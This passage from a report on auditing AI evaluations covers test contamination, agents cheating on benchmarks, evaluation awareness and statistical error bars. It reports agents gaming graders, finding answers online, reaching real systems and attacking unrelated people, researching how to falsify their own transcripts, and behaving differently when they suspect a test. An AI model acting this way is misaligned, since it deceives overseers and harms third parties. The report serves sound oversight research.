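NIST has gone further and set up a program that tests models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, announced on July 27, 2026, will start with models that handle both images and text. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video tasks related to public safety. Researchers and other experts can contribute data sets, and in return NIST tests leading models on them. Developers can submit models to see how they compare with others under the same criteria. Participation is voluntary, and the program will grow in four phases, beginning with a small number of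 outside models and tasks.

NIST has warned that the early results come from too few data sets for people to assume that the scores predict performance in all real-world applications. An evaluator can use blind data to show that a model didn't memorize the answers, but still has to show that the questions were the right ones.

Test questions must stay hidden from the model's developer, and whether they do depends partly on where the model runs. If the evaluator runs a copy on its own computers, the developer doesn't see the questions. If the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's service, they pass through the developer's systems, and only an agreement about logs and training keeps them out of the next model. An auditor should therefore ask how many times the evaluator has used the questions and who has handled them since.

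Secrecy also prevents the public from checking test items for faults. OpenAI could audit the two coding benchmarks because their tasks were public. In a sequestered data set, the same faults could last for years unless the evaluator lets an independent reviewer see the items. An auditor with confidential access should arguably review the items before relying on the scores.

### Answers and loopholes found during the test

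Keeping test items private doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a weak scoring program. NIST found this with a non-public version of CVE-Bench that includes some private tasks. The agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability and prove it by causing a specific effect on a server, but several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability. GPT-4o, for instance, overloaded the server until it stopped responding. NIST calls this grader gaming, meaning the agent satisfies the automatic scoring rule without doing the task.

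NIST found the evidence by searching old evaluation logs with a language model and having people confirm each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that contained the fix, and o4-mini passed the tests for five tasks without properly fixing the problem. Agents also found one Cybench answer in a configuration file that NIST had accidentally left accessible.

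These numbers are small, and NIST says successful cheating seems relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Five tasks out of 498 make up about one percentage point of the score. Attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. The two models that found Cybench answers online were among the newer and more capable ones, which suggests that a benchmark that resists cheating now could become vulnerable as models improve.

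AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model AISI checked had attempted to cheat on its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempted cheating for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

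AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or against the rules, whereas NIST starts from the realistic setting and the evaluator's intent. An auditor needs both definitions. If nobody told an agent not to look up an answer, it may have done nothing wrong by doing so, but its score is still no evidence of the skill being tested.

Some evaluators measure cheating directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in shared storage. In one run, the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models, with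 some rates taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
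| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An auditor can't use these rates to correct a score on another benchmark, because the opportunities to cheat differ. But an auditor has good reason to read more transcripts from a model at the bottom of the table. Gray Swan keeps its items private, so models are unlikely to have memorized them. A low rate could still mean that a model recognized the scenarios as tests.

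### Isolation and transcript review

Evaluators have two main controls over what an agent does during a test. They can isolate it so that it can't reach the answers or the scoring program, and they can read the transcript afterward to see how it got its result.

Evaluators can easily get isolation wrong, even though it is simple in principle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An auditor who read only the instructions would have recorded the test as isolated, so auditors need evidence that the isolation worked, such as network logs or a failed attempt to reach an outside address.

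Full isolation can also make a test less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so AISI gave its agents access too. After agents in a small number of runs took action against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The changes it made before resuming most of its evaluations included tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An evaluator who cuts off internet access altogether can only draw conclusions about what the model can do without looking anything up.

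Transcript review can find cheating that isolation didn't prevent, but only if the reviewers search the right transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents; the fourth was in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which revealed no other incident as serious. Few auditors could search on that scale, and few evaluations need it, but the first search shows why an auditor should ask how the evaluator chose the transcripts.

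Automated reviewers also miss things. AISI improved its monitor several times and still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. It reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well either. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating attempts when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without any written reasoning about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

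A worse problem is an agent that interferes with the record. In a July 2026 incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how a hacking benchmark scored them. The agents also researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check the transcripts. Evaluators should therefore store transcripts where the agent can't change them, much as a financial auditor prefers a statement directly from the bank.

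Impossible items seem to be risky in agent tests. In AISI's most striking case of attempted cheating, AISI had accidentally made a task unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. An evaluator could plant an unanswerable question in a written quiz to catch memorization, but giving an agent an impossible task requires good containment.

### When a model recognizes the test

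A model can recognize a test without having seen any of its items before. It can infer that a scenario is staged from details such as a suspiciously tidy company or an oddly convenient temptation.

The most capable models now often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Anthropic's report on the finished model used a different measure, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice.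 Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models.

The two percentages measure different things. A model can consider the possibility of a test and then ignore it, so AISI's figure doesn't mean the model changed its behavior in 96% of cases. Anthropic's measure is closer to what an auditor needs, but it doesn't show whether the model's choices would otherwise have been better or worse. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

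A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of test runs and a share *b* of real uses. Suppose also that it misbehaves at a rate *s* when it suspects a test and at a rate *u* when it doesn't, whether or not the suspicion is correct. Then

misbehavior in real use − misbehavior in tests = (a − b) × (u − s).

The test result is misleading only if the model is good at telling tests from real use and also behaves very differently when it suspects a test. The three hypothetical models below all misbehave in 1.8% of test runs.

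| | Suspects a test, in tests | Suspects a test, in real use | Misbehaves when suspicious | Misbehaves when not suspicious | Misbehavior in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always suspicious | 96% | 96% | 1% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Model B: recognizes tests and adapts | 96% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Model C: recognizes tests but doesn't adapt | 96% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Only Model B is worse in real use than in the test. An evaluator can't distinguish it from the other two using only the 96% figure from test runs. The evaluator also needs to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, and how it behaves when it has no suspicion. That behavior is hard to measure with tests like these, because only 40 runs in 1,000 would pass without the possibility of a test coming up, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways.

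Another approach is to change what the model believes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards. In a scenario designed to tempt it into a shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the model was told at the start of its instructions that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it).

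peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative, and chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments. Telling a model about a test is also not the same as letting it guess. But if some of the runs without the line already involved suspicion, the true effect could be larger than the one measured. The result also makes Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker harder to interpret, since the model might have recognized some of those scenarios too.

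XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either cause would produce the same good test results, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

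### Why silence and secrecy don't solve it

The International Network asks evaluators to report evaluation awareness where a model expresses it. Finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that the model hadn't recognized the test. AISI's work on cheating shows that a model can take an important action without writing any reasoning about it. Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. A model could likewise recognize a test without mentioning it. Training a model not to mention tests could make the problem worse, since the remarks might disappear while the recognition remained. Anthropic's internal readings are therefore valuable, though they depend on the tools finding the right signal and on a judge interpreting it correctly.

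A model's claim that it is in a test can also be misleading. During an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Auditors should be equally skeptical of a developer who dismisses a bad result because "the model knew it was a test."

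Keeping test items secret protects their content but does little to stop a model from recognizing the test, because an unpublished scenario can still look like a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. But agents are good at finding clues. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

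Making tests more realistic should still help, and evaluators ought to fix the obvious clues that a model is being tested. But they can't easily confirm that they have removed every clue, and a more capable model might notice one that its predecessor missed. Realism can also be dangerous if evaluators achieve it by connecting the test to real systems.

A better aim may be a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, while allowing the model to point out that it may be in a test. In the simple model above, invariance would make *u* equal to *s*, and recognition would no longer matter. But showing that a model has this property requires evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and evaluators lack that evidence.

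### How much of the principle has lasted

An auditor trained in 2020 to ask whether a model had seen the test items would have asked the right question about SWE-bench Verified. Answering it would have required newer methods, such as OpenAI's questioning of models about each task. The old question doesn't cover an agent that looks up a solution during the test. NIST's comparison with the realistic setting covers this case without replacing the older rule, and it doesn't refer to any particular model or benchmark. Auditors need some new skills to make the comparison, such as checking network logs and choosing which transcripts to read, but these are closer to ordinary audit work than to machine learning, so they may be easier to teach.

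Evaluation awareness is a bigger addition. The general rule still explains why it matters, because a model in real use usually has no examiner to impress. But an evaluator can remove a leaked answer or replace a memorized question, and has no equivalent fix when a model has learned what tests look like. Adding awareness to the list of contamination checks could be harmful if auditors concluded that they had dealt with it by using private test questions and finding no suspicious remarks in the transcript.

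The existing controls are imperfect but usable for capability claims. An auditor can establish where the items came from, whether the agent was isolated and how it reached its answers. For claims about conduct, an auditor can report how the model behaved under test and how often it appeared to suspect one, but cannot reliably say how it would behave if it did not suspect a test. Records of real use would help. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI already monitors models during internal use. This can provide some evidence before release, but the model's own developers are not typical users, and the most serious kinds of misbehavior may be too rare to appear in their logs.

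## Reporting uncertainty

A score depends partly on chance, even if the model had no prior exposure to the items and doesn't detect that it is being tested. The evaluator could have chosen other suitable questions, and the model might answer some of the same questions differently next time. Statisticians can estimate how much this variation is likely to change a score, so uncertainty is the easiest of the four principles to quantify. But it is easy to miscalculate, because the right formula depends on what the score is supposed to represent.

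In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) set out the basic formulas for calculating uncertainty in language model evaluations. Miller treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar items. The evaluator uses the model's results on the sample to estimate how it would do on the whole collection.

### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a model has probability *p* of getting a randomly chosen item right, which earns 1 point, and otherwise gets 0. The variance of that item's score (the average squared distance from its mean) is

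p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the *n* items are independent, their variances add up, so the total score has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 80% on 198 items, the size of the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within that distance of its center. The margin is therefore about 5.6 points, and the interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. Halving the margin would require four times as many items.

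This calculation is too optimistic if some of the items are related, such as five questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may miss all five, so its five answers contain less information than answers to five unrelated questions. If the groups have *m* items each and the scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance increases by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

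1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.2, and the margin widens from 5.6 points to about 8.3. The 198 items give the same precision as about 90 independent ones.

Miller gives a more general formula for groups of any size, and the correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's data, its standard error was 0.44 points without the correction and 1.34 with it, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard multiplier and has to know how the evaluator grouped the items.

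### Comparing two models

Now suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 198 items, treated again as independent. Its standard error is 2.6 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 3.9 points.

The second model's lead is then 4 points with a margin of 7.6, or anywhere from −3.6 to 11.6.

The two scores are not really unrelated, because models tend to find the same items hard. An unusually easy set of items would raise both scores, and much of that luck cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. If the two models' item scores have correlation *r*, the paired standard error is

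√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points and the interval narrows to between −0.8 and 8.8. The interval still includes zero, so the evaluator can't rule out that the models are equally good.

This is less surprising at the item level, because with these scores and this correlation the models differ on only about 24 of the 198 items. The second model is right on about 16 of them and the first on about 8. A fair coin tossed 24 times would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time.

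An auditor needs the item-level results to do this calculation, but published tables usually give only the averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that on most benchmarks the paired standard error of the difference is close to the standard error of one model's score. In this example the rule would give 2.8 points instead of 2.4, which is close enough to show that a 4-point lead is not secure.

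It would also be wrong to conclude that the models *are* equally good. If the true difference were 4 points, a test of this size would detect it less than 40% of the time. Miller gives a formula for choosing the number of items in advance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, V is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the models, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting it. In the example, detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 580 items.

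Evaluators who compare many systems need a further correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the example of 8 models with 5 prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairwise comparisons. If all the combinations were equally good, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 39 apparent differences.

### More runs or more items

Evaluators often run each item several times, which is much cheaper than writing new items. This helps only with part of the uncertainty. Let V_items be the variance in the model's success rate from one item to another, and V_runs the average variance between runs of the same item. With *K* runs of each item,

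SE = √((V_items + V_runs/K)/n).

More runs reduce only the second term. At 80% accuracy, the two variances add up to 0.16. If each contributes half, one run of each item gives a margin of 5.6 points, ten runs give 4.1, and an unlimited number would give 3.9. Running 396 items once would also give 3.9. An evaluator who treated the 1,980 answers from ten runs as answers to 1,980 independent items would report a margin of 1.8 points, less than half the correct 4.1.

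A cyber range is the extreme case because it is a single item. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs on Zero Energy are good evidence about that network, but nobody can estimate from one network how much the success rate varies between networks.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing models. Pairing, which compares models item by item, cancels much of the variation between items, and Wang found that the remaining variation usually comes mostly from the runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least about 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

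Wang criticizes evaluators who report only the spread between runs, because this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items. The spread between runs is enough only if the particular items are all that matter, as in a driving test with published questions.

Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to make repeated runs agree. Doing so changes the system being tested and may not remove the uncertainty. In one of Miller's examples, the variation between runs disappears but the variation between items triples, so repeated runs can no longer reduce the total variation.

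### Errors in scoring and choices of settings

Scoring adds another source of error, particularly when the scorer is an AI model. Suppose an AI judge accepts 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 30% = 84.4%. Adding more items would narrow the interval around 84.4% without moving it closer to 80%. The error may also differ between models, since, as UK AISI notes, some studies suggest that AI judges favor longer answers and answers from their own model family.

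Arawjo's simulations suggest that good agreement with human graders, which evaluators often cite to defend an AI judge, isn't enough. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. One plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias looks like a real difference between models.

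A better defense is to have people grade a random sample of the answers and use it to correct the score. If the judge accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − f)/(t − f).

In the example, this turns 84.4% back into 80%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates to correct a statistical test, and allows for the uncertainty in the evaluator's estimates of them. Arawjo recommends a related method that combines the judge's scores with the human grades, and sets a minimum of 15 human-graded items.

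Evaluators can measure how much a setting affects results by varying it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) did this for 141 items from a safety benchmark. Overall differences between three AI judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how they scored particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding judges would therefore have improved precision more than adding prompts or items.

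Those shares don't carry over to other tests. In Parupudi's multiple-choice experiments, the question format and the method of reading the answer mattered far more. An evaluator who used one prompt and one judge has no data on either effect, and an interval computed from the item scores won't include them.

### Small samples

The formula with 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies to find out how many results the formula needs to be reliable. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often.

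The formula fails most obviously when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives a standard error of zero and therefore an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p̂ and z = 1.96 is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 76% to 100%. On the 198-item test, it runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the range from the simpler normal approximation. Small samples matter most for claims that a model cannot do something. If a model fails in all ten runs, an exact 95% interval still includes success rates of up to 31%.

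Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible success rates and update it using the results. If the evaluator treats all rates as equally plausible at first, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures),

and the middle 95% of it is the interval, here from about 75% to just under 100%. This approach extends more easily to complicated tests. When the simulated items came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

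In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at UK AISI develop this idea further with hierarchical models, which let results from one group of tasks inform the estimates for related groups. They designed the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes another way to save money, by sampling only until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance.

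Advice on which statistical methods to use is still changing. Miller recommended the central limit theorem in 2024, and Bowyer and colleagues argued against it for small tests a few months later. Arawjo has since found that an older non-Bayesian method performs better than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian one for paired pass-or-fail results, with better coverage in the worst cases. Arawjo also advises against using the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, for tests with fewer than 100 items.

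All three apply the same standard, that a 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. This suggests that auditors should learn to check coverage, for example by simulation, and treat any particular formula as replaceable.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The difference between repeating runs and adding items is central to NIST's first statistical report on AI evaluation, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items that could have been in the benchmark.

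Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different intervals. In the earlier example with ten runs of each item, the margin for generalized accuracy was 4.1 points. The margin for benchmark accuracy is only 1.2 points, because the choice of items adds no uncertainty and the standard error is √(V_runs/Kn). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

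Keller and colleagues tested 22 advanced models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. They compared simple methods with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the AI models' abilities and the items' difficulty together. The table gives the GPQA-Diamond results as described in *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
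|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the standard deviation divided by √n | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Calculation from repeated runs, without a statistical model | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | – | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The estimates of accuracy themselves were similar for all the methods, so the choice affects mainly how precise the evaluator can claim to be.

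In its simplest form, a GLMM for right-or-wrong answers is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d,

where *p* is the probability that a model answers an item correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the item's difficulty. The difficulties follow a normal distribution, whose spread the evaluator estimates from the data. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages *p* over that whole distribution instead of over the items in the test.

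The narrower interval depends on the assumptions that the items are like random draws from the wider collection, that their difficulties follow the chosen distribution, and that the answers are otherwise independent. The simplest GLMM also assumes that the same items are hard for every AI model. NIST acknowledges that a GLMM needs more assumptions than the simpler methods, but points out that evaluators can check some of them.

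The difficulty estimates can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either people and AI models find different questions hard, or the labels are wrong.

A GLMM also separates variation between items from variation between runs. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table," which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies," which tests logic. Their answers to the same question varied less between runs on the Penguins task, but their performance varied more from one question to another. An evaluator with money for more testing would probably do better to write new Penguins questions and rerun the existing Formal Fallacies questions.

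Arawjo notes that the report covers only right-or-wrong scoring and that very small benchmarks limit what its methods can achieve. Auditors face a bigger difficulty in deciding what the "wider collection" contains. People wrote and selected the GPQA questions rather than drawing them at random from all possible science questions. Two auditors with the same data could compute the same interval and still disagree about whether it applies to "questions in this style" or "graduate-level science." The statistical report doesn't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about construct validity.

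### Reliability as well as average success

An average can hide differences that matter to users, even when it is reported with a good interval. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of success on each run of any task. If a company needs the same task done correctly five days in a row, the first agent will do this for 80% of tasks and the second for only about 33% (0.8⁵).

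Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that evaluators should measure such differences separately. They propose 12 measures in four areas, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Area | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
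| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool failures, changes in data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Accuracy of its stated confidence, ability to tell successes from failures, a combined score |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

To measure outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task several times, finds the share of successes *p* for each task, and averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one that it completes half the time scores 0. The first agent in the example would score 1 and the second 0.36.

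The measure has some statistical uncertainty. With five runs of each task, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average, because an agent often looks more consistent over a handful of runs than it really is. An auditor shouldn't compare consistency scores based on different numbers of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 τ-bench tasks with known errors. Overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months; gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. The models became better at judging their own chances of success, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

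These results come from two benchmarks with one agent framework each, and they predate the GPT-6 models, so they don't establish how reliable the newest agents are. Reliability is worth measuring regardless, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work but a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average.

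The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement for measuring consistency. NIST's draft had presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Repeated runs are expensive, especially if a user wants to know whether an agent will succeed 60 times in a row. If an evaluator assumes a 100% success rate for every task on which the agent succeeded in five out of five runs, the agent will look too reliable. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead estimates how success rates vary across all the tasks, then uses that distribution to calculate the chance of 60 successes. On 3,600 science questions with five runs each, its average error for such long-run measures was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the simple method. On a 30-problem mathematics test,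 the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They contained the reference value from 80 runs for all 20 models, so their width fairly reflected how uncertain estimates from five runs are.

### What the interval leaves out

All these methods estimate how much a score would change if the evaluator drew new items, reran the test or varied another factor included in the analysis. They can't detect an error that affects every item and every run in the same direction.

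Contamination is one such error. Suppose a model has memorized 40 of the 198 items and can answer 75% of the others. It will score about 80%, and the interval from 74.4% to 85.6% only just includes its true ability of 75%. On a test ten times as long with the same share of memorized items, the interval would narrow to between 78.2% and 81.8% and exclude the true value, so the evaluator would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

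Weak elicitation has the opposite effect and gives a narrow interval around a score that is too low. If the benchmark measures the wrong construct, as with BBQ, the interval may be accurate but irrelevant.

Other measurement fields account for such errors. A laboratory often prepares an uncertainty budget, which lists everything that could make its result wrong and estimates the size of each error. The international guide to measurement uncertainty allows some of these estimates to come from judgment instead of repeated measurements. If the errors are independent, the laboratory combines the estimates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In AI evaluation, NIST's draft on benchmarks already draws on the institute's own guide to measurement uncertainty.

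The table is a hypothetical uncertainty budget for the model that the AI judge scored at 84.4%. People checked the judge on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and correcting for the judge's errors gives a score of 80%.

| Source of error | Evidence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items and variation between runs | 198 independent items, one run each | 3.8 points |
| Judge's acceptance of right answers | 98 of 100 accepted | 1.6 points |
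| Judge's acceptance of wrong answers | 30 of 100 accepted | 1.3 points |
| Combined | √(3.8² + 1.6² + 1.3²) | 4.3 points |
| Prompt wording | Only one prompt tried | Not estimated |
| Elicitation | Score still rising at the token limit | Unknown, but ability is probably higher |
| Contamination | Public items, no parallel test | Unknown, but ability is probably lower |
| Construct | No comparison with other tests | No meaningful figure in points |

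Accounting for the judge's errors increases the margin of error from 5.6 points to about 8.5. The resulting interval improves on an ordinary confidence interval because it corrects for the judge's bias and includes the uncertainty in that correction. The evaluator could also estimate the uncertainty due to prompt wording by sampling prompts from a defined range.

Contamination is harder to include. An evaluator with a parallel test could subtract the gap between the two scores from the old score, but the result would be the new score, so it makes more sense to report the new test and drop the old one.

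To set an allowance for imperfect elicitation, evaluators could use records of how much other teams had improved on earlier scores. The allowance would have to extend only upward, since better elicitation mostly reveals more ability. It would also assume that past improvements predict future ones, which is doubtful when newer models gain more from extra tokens.

Uncertainty about the construct doesn't belong in the sum, because "plus or minus 3 points for construct validity" has no clear meaning when the dispute is about what the points measure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also leaves construct coverage out of its framework, since coverage is a question of validity that needs outside evidence. An evaluator who wants to predict something specific, such as an agent's success rate in a particular company, can compare test scores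 with real outcomes and report the prediction error. The reported error is valid only for systems and conditions like those in the comparison.

Errors that have not been quantified can matter more than those that have. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that becomes concerned about a model once it answers 25% of a benchmark correctly. They point out that it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, and an interval helps when a score is that close to the threshold. A model that scored 18% on 198 items would have an interval from about 13% to 23%, which appears safely below the threshold. But if its score had risen by 8 points the last time the evaluator doubled the token budget, another doubling could take it past 25%.

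## How similar principles have lasted in other fields

The evidence that principles of method outlast AI tests covers only a few years. Psychological testing, laboratory measurement and clinical trials have had written principles for 30 to 70 years, and in all three fields the principles survived even though the tools changed a great deal. But the experts who maintain the principles had to keep rewriting the guidance on how to apply them, and practitioners often followed the principles poorly when nobody checked.

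### Testing standards since 1954

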